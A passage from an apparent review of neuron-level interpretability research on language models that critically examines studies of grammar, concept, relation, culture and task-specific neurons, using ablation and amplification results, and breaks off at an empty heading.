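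To control for meaning, the researchers replaced a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, checked that the sentence was still grammatical, and looked for units that distinguished the original from the altered version. They read the 13.3% overlap between these units and the agreement units as a sign that agreement units respond mainly to grammar. But that figure is closer to the overlap between different kinds of agreement than to the overlap between agreement and other grammatical rules. Agreement errors also usually change a single noun, verb or determiner, so some of the shared units may respond to an unexpected word of any kind.

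Different kinds of agreement also shared units in Russian and Chinese, though not every kind did. In Gemma, 10.0% of the Russian agreement units were also English agreement units, compared with 2.2% of the Chinese ones. Across 57 languages, those with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement. Grammar may not be the whole explanation, because such languages often share vocabulary and endings too. Serbo-Croatian and Czech, the pair with the highest overlap (71.8%), are both Slavic.

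### Which layers and which neurons

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also searched the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts separately. Most agreement units were in the feed-forward part, and those for subject-verb agreement were concentrated in the final layers.

*Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs*, a 2025 study of the Qwen3 model, scores every neuron by how reliably its activation at the last token separates the acceptable sentence in a pair from the unacceptable one. The pairs come from BLiMP and a second collection that tests knowledge of concepts. The average score per layer peaks in early layers for syntax and word forms, and in later layers for concepts and rules that involve meaning. The study then groups the neurons from the peak layers by similarity, and finds that some groups respond to one kind of contrast and others to many.

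The method needs no trained probe, but a high score does not establish that Qwen3 uses the neuron. The two studies' findings about layers do not necessarily conflict, because a layer's average can be high when many of its neurons respond slightly, while a list of the top 1% includes only the few that respond strongly.

*Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) tests whether certain neurons, not originally selected for grammar, are necessary for it. The outputs of these "Wasserstein neurons" depart strongly from a bell curve, and the neurons turn very similar inputs into very different values. The intervention sets only their negative pre-activations, the values below zero before the activation function is applied, to zero.

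*Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* reports that this intervention sharply lowered performance on BLiMP. Doing the same to many more neurons of other kinds left grammar largely intact, even when it damaged general text prediction equally. This is a stricter control than random neurons. On non-grammatical benchmarks, intervening on the control neurons did more damage. The original neurons may still not be specific to grammar, however. The two sentences in a minimal pair are similar, so neurons that separate similar inputs should help with any such pair, including one that differs only in meaning.

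### Neurons for word classes

Telling nouns from verbs is a separate ability from making them agree. Durrani and colleagues trained probes to recognise the class of the word a model was reading. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked instead for neurons that affect the class of the next word. They gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences rather than minimal pairs. To estimate how much each feed-forward neuron contributed to the prediction, they raised its activation from zero to its actual value in ten steps and added up the gradients.

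They kept the 5,228 neurons (1.1% of the total) that were often influential and whose influence was unevenly spread across nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Ablating these neurons changed the class of the predicted word in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with 3.6% for random neurons. The effect was largest for adjectives, at 59.2%, and smallest for nouns, at 22.3%.

Random neurons are too weak a control here. The selected neurons were already influential, and ablating influential neurons is likely to change the next word, and often its class, even if they have nothing to do with grammar. A fairer comparison would use neurons with equal influence on the prediction but no preference for a word class.

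Saki Norouzi and colleagues also trained a classifier on new sentences. Using 97 neurons in the last layer, it predicted the class of the next word with 91% accuracy, whereas always guessing "noun" would be right about 42% of the time. But its input was a list of which neurons had contributed most to the model's prediction, rather than the neurons' activations, and that list already depends on the word the model was about to produce.

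The choice of sentences adds another feature that correlates with the next word's class. The researchers kept a sentence only if the original next word and ten continuations written by GPT-4o-mini all belonged to the same class. This makes the expected class clear, but it favours contexts where the preceding words determine it, as "the very" does for adjectives. A neuron that responds to "very" would then look like an adjective neuron. The results are good evidence that a small share of neurons strongly affects which class comes next, but weaker evidence that those neurons represent the class itself.

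### Tests borrowed from psychology

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have their own sets of paired sentences. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons*, used three of them on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

- matching invented words to shapes, since people tend to find "takete" spiky and "maluma" round
- guessing a person's gender from an invented name, such as "Pelcra" or "Pelcrad"
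- continuing "Gary scared Anna because" and "Gary feared Anna because", where people usually choose "he" after "scared" and "she" after "feared"

They used half of the items to estimate how much each neuron favoured the expected answer over the alternative, by multiplying the neuron's activation by its gradient. They then changed the top neurons and tested the model on the other half. The table gives the average difference in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. A difference of 0.60 means that the expected answer is about 1.8 times as probable as the alternative.

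| Task | Unchanged | Top 5 set to zero | Top 50 set to zero | Random 50 set to zero | Top 50 doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape from sound | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.01 | −0.12 | −0.38 |
| Gender from name | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 1.13 |
| Cause from verb | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 3.47 |

Changing fifty neurons removed nearly the whole effect on the second and third tasks, while changing random neurons made almost no difference. On the first task, the model's preference was not distinguishable from zero, and changing neurons had no meaningful effect. Duan and colleagues conclude that a model has specialised neurons for the abilities it displays, but not for others.

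The data do not establish the second half of that conclusion. If the model has no consistent preference, ablation has no effect to remove, and the neurons that seem to favour the right answer on one half of the items probably do so by chance. We would therefore expect the same result whether or not GPT-2 XL has neurons that link sounds to shapes. Even its success on names was borderline (p = 0.053), so only the task with "scared" and "feared" clearly shows an ability that depends on particular neurons.

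The names also differ in their final letters, so the neurons for that task may respond to a final "a" rather than to gender more broadly. The verb task is better designed, because a neuron that always favoured "he" would help with "scared" and hurt with "feared". But a neuron could still pass the test by distinguishing two lists of verbs, without representing who causes the feeling and who has it. Passive sentences such as "Anna was scared by Gary because" would test this, since they keep the verb and reverse the order of the people.

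### Who did what to whom

Semantic roles include who causes a feeling and who has it. The agent performs the action and the patient undergoes it, so the lawyer is the agent in both "the lawyer saved the author" and "the author was saved by the lawyer". There is little evidence for neurons that track such roles.

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) made the most direct search, in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*. They trained four small models, with 0.4 to 57 million parameters excluding embeddings, and looked for feed-forward neurons whose activity differed between semantic roles (agents, times, locations and manners). They then disabled the neurons for one role, trained the model to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?", and scored it on questions about that role. The table gives the change in score in percentage points.

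| Role | 0.4 million | 3.2 million | 18.9 million | 56.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | −2.9 | −1.9 | +1.9 | +14.4 |
| Time | −2.4 | −4.9 | −2.4 | −4.9 |
| Location | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Manner | +3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +3.8 |

Disabling the agent neurons hurt the two smaller models and helped the two larger ones. Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that larger models represent agents more redundantly, so these neurons start to interfere. Time neurons were the only ones whose removal hurt models of every size.

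Each of these numbers comes from a single training run, and the models did badly on the test even before ablation, with overall scores between 2.2% and 7.6%. The scores for time also exactly match whole numbers of correct answers out of 41. If there were 41 such questions, the consistent effect of the time neurons is a difference of one or two questions per model. The result for agents is somewhat firmer, because a similar weakening with size appeared over five runs in GPT-2 and Pythia models, with random neurons as a control.

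The sentences were not minimal pairs, so the roles were correlated with other properties. Agents are usually subjects that come before the verb and refer to people or animals. Expressions of time contain words like "yesterday". A neuron that responds to any of these properties could be mistaken for a role neuron.

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, controlled for such cues with reversible sentences, in which either person could plausibly be the agent. They compared the hidden states of BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B. In all four models, the hidden states for "the lawyer saved the author" were more similar to those for "the author saved the lawyer", which reverses the roles, than to those for "the author was saved by the lawyer", which keeps them. People who rated the same pairs judged the sentences with the same roles to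 be more similar.

A small group of units could still represent the roles while the rest reflect word order. To look for such a group, Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 sentences in 12 constructions, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They used many constructions because, with only active and passive sentences, a classifier could work out the roles from the order of the nouns and the presence of "by". They trained a classifier to judge from the hidden states whether two sentences had the same roles, and tested it on constructions it had not seen. They found little evidence of the roles in any subset of hidden-state dimensions, although some of BERT's attention heads captured them.

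That negative result is not conclusive either, because the classifier was linear and worked on the difference between two hidden states. Suppose a unit is at 1 when the man is the agent and −1 when the woman is. Two sentences with the same roles differ by 0, and two with opposite roles differ by 2 or −2, depending on their order. No single cutoff puts 0 on one side and both 2 and −2 on the other, so the classifier could easily miss a unit that tracked the roles perfectly. The experiment also tested hidden-state dimensions rather than feed-forward neurons. A more informative experiment would use these reversible sentences to select feed-forward neurons, ablate them, and test whether the model could still identify the agent in a new construction.

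## Neurons tied to concepts, relations and subject matter

Subject matter is harder to isolate than grammar. A sentence about birds differs from a sentence about chairs in most of its words, and a neuron that responds differently to the two could be responding to any of those words. Researchers have mostly collected many texts about each subject and ranked neurons by how well their activations distinguish the subjects, or by how much they contribute to the right answer.

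### The sentiment neuron and the expert units

The best-known early example is a sentiment unit in a model that was not trained to classify sentiment. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained an LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then fitted classifiers to the units' final values, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and noticed one unit that corresponded to sentiment. A single cutoff on its value classified 92.3% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

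When Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at 1 or −1 while the model wrote reviews, the reviews were favourable or unfavourable respectively, although some negative ones contained favourable sentences. The unit therefore influences what the model writes. It is a memory cell rather than a feed-forward neuron, but it can be compared with the skill neurons in RoBERTa, the best of which did about as well on IMDB with a tuned prompt. The LSTM had no prompt, so a unit can predict the answer to the sentiment question this well without responding to the question.

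Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, extended the search to 1,641 concepts, which they took from a dictionary database that lists the separate senses of each word. For each concept, they collected between 100 and 1,000 sentences that contained it and between 100 and 1,000 that did not. They took a unit's highest value at any token as its response to a sentence, ranked the sentences by that response, and scored the ranking by its average precision:

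precision at a sentence = share of sentences ranked at or above it that contain the concept

average precision = average of that number over all sentences that contain the concept

Suppose three of five sentences are about birds, and a unit ranks them bird, bird, other, bird, other. The precision is 1/1 at the first bird sentence, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third, so the average precision is 0.92. A perfect ranking scores 1. With many sentences, a random ranking scores about the fraction of sentences that contain the concept.

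Suau and colleagues scored 221,184 units in RoBERTa-large, including attention units, on how well they detected concepts, and called the best ones expert units. The median concept had seven units with an average precision of at least 0.95, but that figure comes from the easier of two tests, in which the sentences without the concept also lack the word for it. A unit that responds to the word "chair" in any sense would get a perfect score. In the harder test, both groups of sentences contain the same word in different senses, such as "chair" for a seat and for a professorship. With strict cutoffs, RoBERTa-large had an expert for 197 of the 1,344 concepts in the easier test and only 15 of the 297 in the harder one, even though the harder test had a slightly lower cutoff. Many of the experts may therefore respond to words rather than concepts.

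Some neurons distinguish between senses of a word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) ablated such neurons by replacing their activations with their averages, then measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Across 53 words in GPT-2, perplexity rose by 0.55 on sentences with the targeted sense and fell by 0.10 on sentences with the other sense. When the same number of neurons that do not distinguish the senses were ablated, perplexity fell by 0.07 on sentences with the targeted sense and rose by 0.17 on the others. In models with up to 345 million parameters, ablating sense-selective neurons changed the model's predictions three to five times as much as ablating comparison neurons. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, it changed them only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much.

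Suau and colleagues also measured how far concepts share units, using the top 1% for each concept. "Chair" as furniture and "table" had a Jaccard overlap of 0.458, so they shared about 1,390 of the 2,212 units in each set. Two random sets of that size would have an overlap of about 0.005. "Chair" as a professorship overlapped instead with "fellow" and "director". The top 1% of units for "chair" as furniture evidently respond more to furniture in general, or to the inside of a house, than to chairs specifically.

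A final experiment tested whether the expert units affect how GPT-2 large continues "Once upon a time". The top units for "bird" were held at their typical values for text that mentions birds. With 40 units held, the sample was about treasures and a horse. With 60, sparrows appeared, and with 200 the model mostly repeated the word "bird".

### Relations and concepts in the same model

Recent studies still use average precision. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) applies it to psychological concepts, and *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to both relations and concepts in Llama 2 7B and 13B. In a question like "The CEO of NVIDIA is?", the relation (chief executive of) determines what information is requested, and the concept (company) is the kind of thing the question is about. The second study is therefore one of the closest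 comparisons between neurons for a task and neurons for a concept.

Liu and colleagues used 12 relations, including father, mother, occupation and the country of a landmark, with more than 300 facts each. They set aside 50 facts per relation for testing and discarded questions that the model got wrong. They compared the remaining questions with four times as many about other relations, averaged each neuron's output over the tokens of a question, and kept the 3,000 neurons with the highest average precision.

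Their "neurons" are the individual outputs of the three weight matrices in each feed-forward layer. A neuron in the usual sense can therefore be counted twice, once for each set of input weights, and each output of the third matrix combines many neurons. The 7B model has 835,584 of these units, so 3,000 is 0.36% of them.

For concepts, they sorted the subjects of the facts into 11 types, such as company, landmark, person and superhero. They used prompts like "Lincoln has a", in which only the name reveals the type, and again kept the top 3,000.

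Two random sets of 3,000 units in the 7B model would share about 11. The sets for occupation and sporting position shared 297, and those for father and mother shared 2,053. The father and mother questions concern many of the same celebrities, which may explain part of that overlap. The selection rule also does little to separate the two relations. If there are 100 questions about fathers and 400 split equally among the other 11 relations, about 36 concern mothers. A neuron that responds equally to both parents and to nothing else would then have an average precision of about 0.74 for "father", compared with 0.2 for a random neuron.

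In the 13B model, the largest overlaps between relations and concepts mostly made sense. The neurons for "company" overlapped with those for a company's chief executive, and the neurons for "city" with those for a company's headquarters. But most neurons belonged only to relation sets or only to concept sets, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the model represents relations and concepts largely separately. This is some of the better evidence for a distinction between the question in a prompt and its subject matter. It would be stronger if the relation and concept sets came from the same prompts. The relation prompts were questions ending in "Answer:" and the concept prompts were unfinished statements, so some of the separation may come from the format.

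### What happened without them

For most relations, setting the relation's 3,000 neurons to zero clearly lowered accuracy on the test questions, whereas zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The test questions had different subjects from the questions used to select the neurons, so the neurons do not simply store facts about particular people or companies.

The relations differed widely in how many neurons had to be ablated to reduce accuracy. Ablating only 50 neurons reduced accuracy on the constellations of stars from 80% to 50%, while ablating 50,000 still left accuracy on occupations at about 20%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a relation with fewer possible answers depends on fewer neurons. Ablation also tended to affect frequent facts less than rare ones, although the difference was statistically significant only in the 13B model.

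Facts did not depend on separate groups of neurons either. Across the 12 relations, the 7B model answered 103 test questions correctly without the top 1,000 neurons but failed them without the top 3,000. Ablating only the additional 2,000 neurons made it fail 25 of these questions, so those neurons alone did not hold most of the facts. The model failed the other 78 only when both groups were ablated.

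Ablating the neurons for one relation also affected accuracy on others. In both models, removing the neurons for a star's constellation lowered accuracy on a landmark's continent, perhaps because both relations involve location. In the 7B model, ablating the neurons for five of the other 11 relations improved accuracy on a person's mother. These side effects followed no consistent pattern between the two models, even though both had the same training data.

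The concept neurons had a less consistent effect. Liu and colleagues tested them on 100 factual questions about each type of subject. Accuracy fell sharply for Pokémon, superheroes and stars. In the 13B model, however, it stayed about the same for people and rose for presidents.

They offer two explanations for the weak effects. The knowledge may be spread over many more than 3,000 neurons, so that enough remains after ablation. If so, accuracy should fall as more neurons are ablated, as it did for relations. Alternatively, the selected neurons may hold facts that the test did not cover. All the questions about presidents were about historical dates, and neurons that store other facts about presidents would not help answer them. Removing those neurons could even reduce confusion, which would explain the improvement. In that case, a wider range of questions should reveal the damage.

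Another, simpler possibility is that the neurons encode that Lincoln is a president, but the model retrieves the date from the name "Lincoln" without using that information. In that case, more ablation would do little harm to answers about dates, even if the questions were different, but it might harm answers to questions that depend on the category itself, such as "Was Lincoln a president?"

### School subjects

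In *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) studied broader subject matter, using 552 high-school questions in biology, physics, chemistry, mathematics, computer science and geography. They gave Llama 2 7B lettered options so that a single token would show its choice. For each question, they added up gradients in steps, as Saki Norouzi and colleagues did for word classes, to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the probability of the right letter.

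A neuron can score well on this measure just by helping to produce the letter "B". Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied each neuron's score by a weight:

weight = log(number of questions / (number on which the neuron scores highly + 1))

With 552 questions, a neuron that scores highly on 9 of them gets about 2.3 times the weight of one that scores highly on 99. The method also removes any neuron that scores highly on more than 30% of questions. The removed neurons that were examined mostly promoted option letters, punctuation and common words. This filter is meant to exclude neurons tied to the form of the task, and it left about 13 neurons per question.

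Doubling these neurons' values changed the probability of the right answer 4.4 times as much on the original question as on unrelated ones, and setting them to zero changed it 5.6 times as much. The neurons were selected using the original question, so this shows that they matter for that question but doesn't show that they are specific to biology or physics.

Chen and colleagues pooled the neurons for all the questions in each subject and found an overlap of 0.35 to 0.49 between any two subjects. When they did the same for factual questions in six languages, the overlap between languages was only 0.02 to 0.13. They infer that single neurons tend to store concepts from several subjects but prefer one language. However, the subject questions were all in English and all came from school exams, so neurons for English or for exam questions could appear in every subject's set and raise the overlap.

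Chen and colleagues also predicted answers to new questions using only the activity of the pooled neurons. They got 96% right in biology and 89% in geography, the same as the full model, and 67% in chemistry, where the full model got 71%. The neurons they found by searching for subject knowledge therefore also predict the correct answer, as skill neurons do.

### The same meaning in different languages

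Chen and colleagues' weighting exaggerates the separation between languages, so the low overlap may not mean that a model stores the same knowledge separately for each one. Their questions for comparing languages covered the same five relations, such as birthplace and employer, in all six languages. A neuron that helped with birthplaces in every language would score highly on many questions, and the weighting would therefore count it less.

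Liu and colleagues found more sharing between languages. They selected relation neurons using English questions, translated the test questions into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese, and ablated the same neurons. Accuracy fell in nearly all the languages. The drop also makes it less likely that the neurons respond only to English words such as "father", which the English test questions shared with the ones used for selection. In one of the exceptions, ablating the 13B model's neurons for a landmark's country reduced accuracy to zero in English but not in German.

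Multilingual models also seem to share units for emotional meaning across languages. In *The Emergence of Semantic Units in Massively Multilingual Models*, de Varda and Marelli (2024) studied valence (how pleasant a meaning is) and arousal (how exciting or calming it is) in 13 languages. Valence is close to what the sentiment neuron tracked. The units they examined were hidden-state dimensions in mBERT and XLM-R. The units that processed valence and arousal overlapped significantly between languages, and greater overlap was associated with better encoding of these properties.

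### Culture

Culture is hard to separate from language because, for example, most writing about Danish customs is in Danish. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke (2025) tried to separate the two by applying the entropy score for language-specific neurons first to Wikipedia in six languages, and then to proverbs, survey answers, literature and other cultural texts in the same languages. They classified a neuron as purely cultural if it was among the 1% with the lowest entropy on the cultural texts but was not specific to the matching language on Wikipedia.

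Averaged over four models, 56.7% of the culture neurons passed. Ablating these neurons made the models worse at predicting the matching culture's texts but had little effect on predicting other cultures' texts. They accounted for about 76% of the damage from ablating all the culture neurons.

Subtraction is a weak control, though. It treats a neuron just outside the lowest 1% on Wikipedia as unrelated to language. It might do the same with a neuron that responds to informal German, because the cultural texts include slang and dialect, which are rare in an encyclopedia. Every culture's texts were also in its own language, so the ablation test could not separate culture from language. The entropy score rules out any neuron that fires equally on all six cultures, yet Namazifard and Galke take the absence of a neuron shared by all six as a sign that cultural representations are highly specific.

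Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked questions about 16 countries and regions, such as what preschool children in the UK commonly eat as a snack. They asked every question in English to keep the language fixed. They scored each unit by its activation times its gradient, then subtracted its score on the same prompt without the question to remove units that only help to choose among the options. They also excluded units that mattered for finding a country's name in a passage.

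Yamamoto and colleagues selected the units using questions about food, sport and work, then tested them on questions about education, family and holidays. The selected units made up less than 1% of those examined and included some in the attention layers. The table gives accuracy in percent on the new questions, where guessing would score 25%, and on CommonsenseQA, a general test of common sense, where guessing would score 20%.

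| Model | Culture, no ablation | Culture, culture units ablated | Culture, random units ablated | Common sense, no ablation | Common sense, culture units ablated | Common sense, random units ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.2 | 37.9 | 63.6 | 79.7 | 75.1 | 79.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.4 | 40.0 | 62.2 | 80.9 | 79.3 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 66.0 | 35.8 | 65.5 | 81.8 | 75.2 | 80.9 |
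| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2 | 32.2 | 57.8 | 76.7 | 52.0 | 72.8 |
| Phi-4 | 63.9 | 35.1 | 63.3 | 80.4 | 70.6 | 78.9 |
| Falcon3 10B | 58.0 | 35.5 | 57.6 | 79.7 | 71.9 | 78.9 |

The cultural scores fell by 21 to 30 points. Yamamoto and colleagues describe general language tasks as largely unaffected. This is accurate for recognising paraphrases and for most models on the other tests. The exception is Llama 3.1 8B, which lost almost as much on common sense as on culture. Some of the common-sense questions depend on cultural knowledge, but every model was given the same questions.

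Yamamoto and colleagues also selected units for individual countries. Ablating a country's units usually hurt performance on questions about that country most, and they report that related countries suffered too, such as Spain when they ablated Mexico's units. But Spain was also the second most affected country when they ablated China's units and when they ablated the UK's, so questions about Spain may just be easy to disrupt.

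Namazifard and Galke found culture neurons mainly in the upper layers, but Yamamoto and colleagues found them in the early and middle layers. When Yamamoto and colleagues repeated Namazifard and Galke's subtraction method on Gemma 3 12B, it left only 60 purely cultural neurons for Danish and 80 for German. Ablating these neurons had little effect on text prediction or on cultural questions in English. Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that most of the neurons were really language neurons. The failure is not conclusive, because they used a version of the model trained to follow instructions and the original study did not. Still, the culture neurons they identified themselves have better support, because ablating them also lowered scores on questions in each country's own language.

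### What "specific" can mean for thousands of neurons

The size of these sets limits how specific their members can be. If every relation needed 3,000 separate units, Llama 2 7B would have enough for only 278 relations, and it has surely learned more than that. At seven expert units per concept, RoBERTa-large would have enough for more than 31,000 concepts. So a set of seven could be specific to one concept, but most units in a set of thousands must have other uses. Comparing a relation with only 11 others will miss most of those uses. Selecting a fixed number of neurons also produces a full list for any category, even if the model has no neurons specific to it.

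Which units are selected also depends on the test. Yamamoto and colleagues repeated their selection on Gemma 3 12B with questions about etiquette instead of everyday life. Each search found about 8,000 units, but only 1,347 were in both sets, a Jaccard overlap of 0.09. That is far more than chance would produce, but low for two sets with the same label.

The shared units were not self-contained either. Ablating them alone lowered the score on everyday culture by 9 points, and ablating the other etiquette units alone lowered it by 2. Ablating both groups lowered it by 17, more than the sum of the two separate effects. As with the relation neurons, the damage depends on which other neurons remain, so no fixed share of the damage can be attributed to any one neuron.

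Yamamoto and colleagues found that even the highest-ranked units helped with only some questions. The top unit for culture in general had a positive effect on 29% of the questions examined, across many countries and topics. The top unit for Iran helped with 38% of the questions about Iran and also with some about neighbouring Azerbaijan. The researchers conclude that such units hold pieces of knowledge and do not signal that a question is about culture or about Iran. "Specific to Iran" therefore describes the average effect of the whole set, but not what any one neuron in it responds to.

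## Silencing and amplifying the neurons found for one task

Wang and colleagues found that adding noise to RoBERTa's skill neurons hurt performance on a task more than adding noise to random neurons did. But neurons that the model needs for every task would give the same result. To call a neuron task-specific, researchers also have to show that the model can do other tasks without it. Several studies since 2024 have therefore selected neurons for one task, silenced or amplified them, and measured performance on both that task and others.

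### Choosing neurons by their gradients

Most of these studies score neurons by their gradients. Leng and Xiong (2025), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, multiply each neuron's activation by its gradient, as Yin and colleagues did for programming languages, to estimate the loss without that neuron:

loss without the neuron ≈ loss − activation × gradient

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and a gradient of −0.03. Setting it to zero would raise the loss by about 0.06, so the neuron helps with the task. If the gradient were 0.03 instead, setting the neuron to zero would lower the loss by about 0.06, so the neuron hinders the task. Leng and Xiong ignore the sign when they multiply activation by gradient, so the neuron scores 0.06 in both cases. Their "task-specific" neurons can therefore include some that make the model worse at the task.

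The approximation also scores each neuron separately, so two neurons that duplicate each other may both get low scores even if silencing both would make the model's answer wrong. Researchers can therefore use the scores only to choose candidates, which they still have to silence to see the effect.

If the selected neurons are specific to the target task, silencing them should make the model fail at that task but not at the others. Silencing the same number of random neurons should do little harm to performance on any task.

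### Eight tasks in Llama 2

In *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?*, Song, He and colleagues (2024) ran this test on Llama 2 7B Chat, which is trained for conversation. They used eight tasks and included five worked examples in each prompt.

A chat model's prompt contains special tokens that separate the instructions, the user's turns and the answers. Song and colleagues added noise at different tokens and found that noise at these special tokens lowered the probability of the correct label most. They therefore calculated the model's loss in predicting the special tokens, and selected the 17,613 neurons (5% of the total) whose gate weights had the largest gradients. They inhibited these neurons by multiplying the activations by 0 or 0.05, whichever worked better for each task.

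The table gives average accuracy in percent, first on the task used to select the neurons and then on the other seven.

| Neurons inhibited | Target task | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| Random | 55.3 | 54.2 |
| Selected by the entropy score for language neurons | 42.3 | 35.3 |
| Selected by gradients at all tokens | 36.1 | 39.8 |
| Selected by gradients at the markers | 13.8 | 26.8 |

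Silencing random neurons had little effect, so the method clearly finds neurons that the model depends on. But silencing the selected neurons lowered performance by 43 points on the target task and by 30 points on the other tasks. The 30-point loss doesn't fit Song and colleagues' definition of task-specific neurons, which requires a large effect on one task and a minimal effect on others.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In the next table, each row is the task whose neurons Song and colleagues inhibited, each column is the task they tested, and each cell is the percentage of its original accuracy that the tested task kept. If the neurons were specific to one task, the diagonal would be close to 0 and all other cells close to 100.

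| Neurons inhibited | Questions | Sentiment | Clarification | Legal | Topic | Cause | Emotion | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a text | 2 | 18 | 74 | 25 | 18 | 73 | 32 | 101 |
| Sentiment of a tweet | 24 | 5 | 49 | 15 | 35 | 36 | 12 | 62 |
| Whether a query is clarified correctly | 100 | 30 | 26 | 29 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 52 |
| Whether a legal sentence overrules a decision | 19 | 24 | 59 | 21 | 21 | 73 | 31 | 97 |
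| Topic of a news article | 19 | 49 | 80 | 19 | 6 | 84 | 58 | 72 |
| Whether one event results from another | 81 | 34 | 70 | 27 | 20 | 66 | 61 | 69 |
| Emotion in a tweet | 22 | 12 | 70 | 12 | 13 | 57 | 6 | 84 |
| Whether two medical questions match | 115 | 36 | 37 | 54 | 49 | 64 | 104 | 58 |

In three of the eight rows, inhibition hurt at least one other task more than the target task. When the neurons for cause and effect were inhibited, that task kept 66% of its accuracy, while topic classification kept only 20%. Inhibiting the neurons for matching medical questions hurt four other tasks more than the matching task.

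Inhibiting the emotion neurons cut accuracy to 12% of its original level on sentiment and legal classification, and to 13% on topic classification. Song and colleagues attribute the sentiment drop to the similarity between the emotion and sentiment tasks, which is plausible because both involve feelings in tweets, but this similarity cannot explain the drop in legal classification.

### A lost skill or a lost answer

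The scoring method may explain this result. Song and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the expected label, so a model that recognised a tweet as positive but wrote something other than "positive" would get no credit.

This seems to have happened often. Sentiment accuracy fell from 68.8% to 3.3%. The task has only two labels, "positive" and "negative", so a model that could no longer judge sentiment but still gave one of them would be right about half the time if the labels were balanced. The model must therefore have either chosen the wrong label almost every time or rarely given a label at all.

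The sample outputs suggest that the inhibited model failed to give labels. When asked for the sentiment of a tweet, it generated an announcement of great news and an introduction to the biggest stars in pop culture. When asked whether two medical questions matched, it generated "Man, that was fast!" and a promise of answers to some questions. These replies are fluent but contain no label, so they don't show whether the model could still do the tasks.

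The selection method makes this problem more likely because it looks for neurons that affect the model's predictions of the markers showing where an answer begins and ends. Many of the selected neurons may therefore help the model keep to the format of the worked examples. If so, inhibiting them would hurt performance on any task that needs a short, exact answer, which would explain much of the harm to unrelated tasks.

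Antverg and Belinkov had run into a similar problem in 2021. When they set 80% to 90% of the dimensions in a word's representation to zero, multilingual BERT made many errors, but most were nonsensical punctuation rather than words with the wrong gender or number. The large drop in accuracy was again poor evidence that the model had lost the ability under study.

Song and colleagues checked whether inhibition had damaged the model's general language ability by measuring its perplexity on a separate set of instructions and responses. Perplexity was 3.48 before inhibition and between 3.34 and 3.68 after. They conclude that the neurons are involved in understanding and carrying out tasks, and that inhibiting them leaves the model's language ability intact.

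The result does rule out a general collapse, since nothing happened in Llama 2 like the collapse that Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*. When they silenced five units in Llama 3 8B Instruct, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.9 to about 1.5 million.

However, perplexity can stay stable even if the model loses the answer format. Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a text, and the model sees the correct earlier tokens each time it predicts the next one. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, and inhibition makes the first word of the answer 1,000 times less probable but changes no other prediction. The average loss rises by ln(1,000)/200, or 0.035 nats, which would raise perplexity from 3.48 to only 3.60. That is within the range that Song and colleagues observed, even though the model would almost never begin its answer correctly.

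A better test would compare only the probabilities of the permitted labels. If "positive" remained more probable than "negative" for favourable tweets, the model could still judge sentiment, whatever it wrote. Reading the altered outputs also helps. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after neurons for physical reasoning were silenced, the output was still well formed but its conclusions were wrong, which a lost format would not explain.

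### Amplifying the same neurons

If certain neurons carry out a task, strengthening them might improve the model's performance on it. Song and colleagues multiplied the activations of the selected neurons by 1.5 or 2, again choosing the better value for each task. Accuracy rose on five tasks and fell on three, but three of the five gains were only 0.3 points. The largest gain was on cause and effect, from 54.4% to 59.5%, and the largest loss was on legal classification, from 76.0% to 69.0%.

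Amplification did not improve average accuracy on the target tasks, which was originally 56.8%. The paper reports an average of 54.0% after amplification, although its eight individual scores average 55.9%. The gains that did occur were not specific to the target task. For example, amplifying the emotion neurons raised accuracy on emotion by 1% of its original value and on question answering by 10%.

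Some of the improvements were also only changes in format. In one example, the unaltered model answered "7" and the amplified model answered "seven", which was the expected label. In another, the unaltered model wrote the correct label but then began a new question, and amplification made it stop after the label. Both count as improvements under exact matching, although the model had already found the right answer. Other examples show a change of judgement, such as a tweet that the unaltered model called negative and the amplified model correctly called positive.

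Duan and colleagues had more success with amplification when they doubled 50 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They compared the scores of two fixed continuations, so the model could not lose credit for the format of its answer. Changing 50 neurons also disturbs a model much less than changing 17,613.

### The same test in newer models

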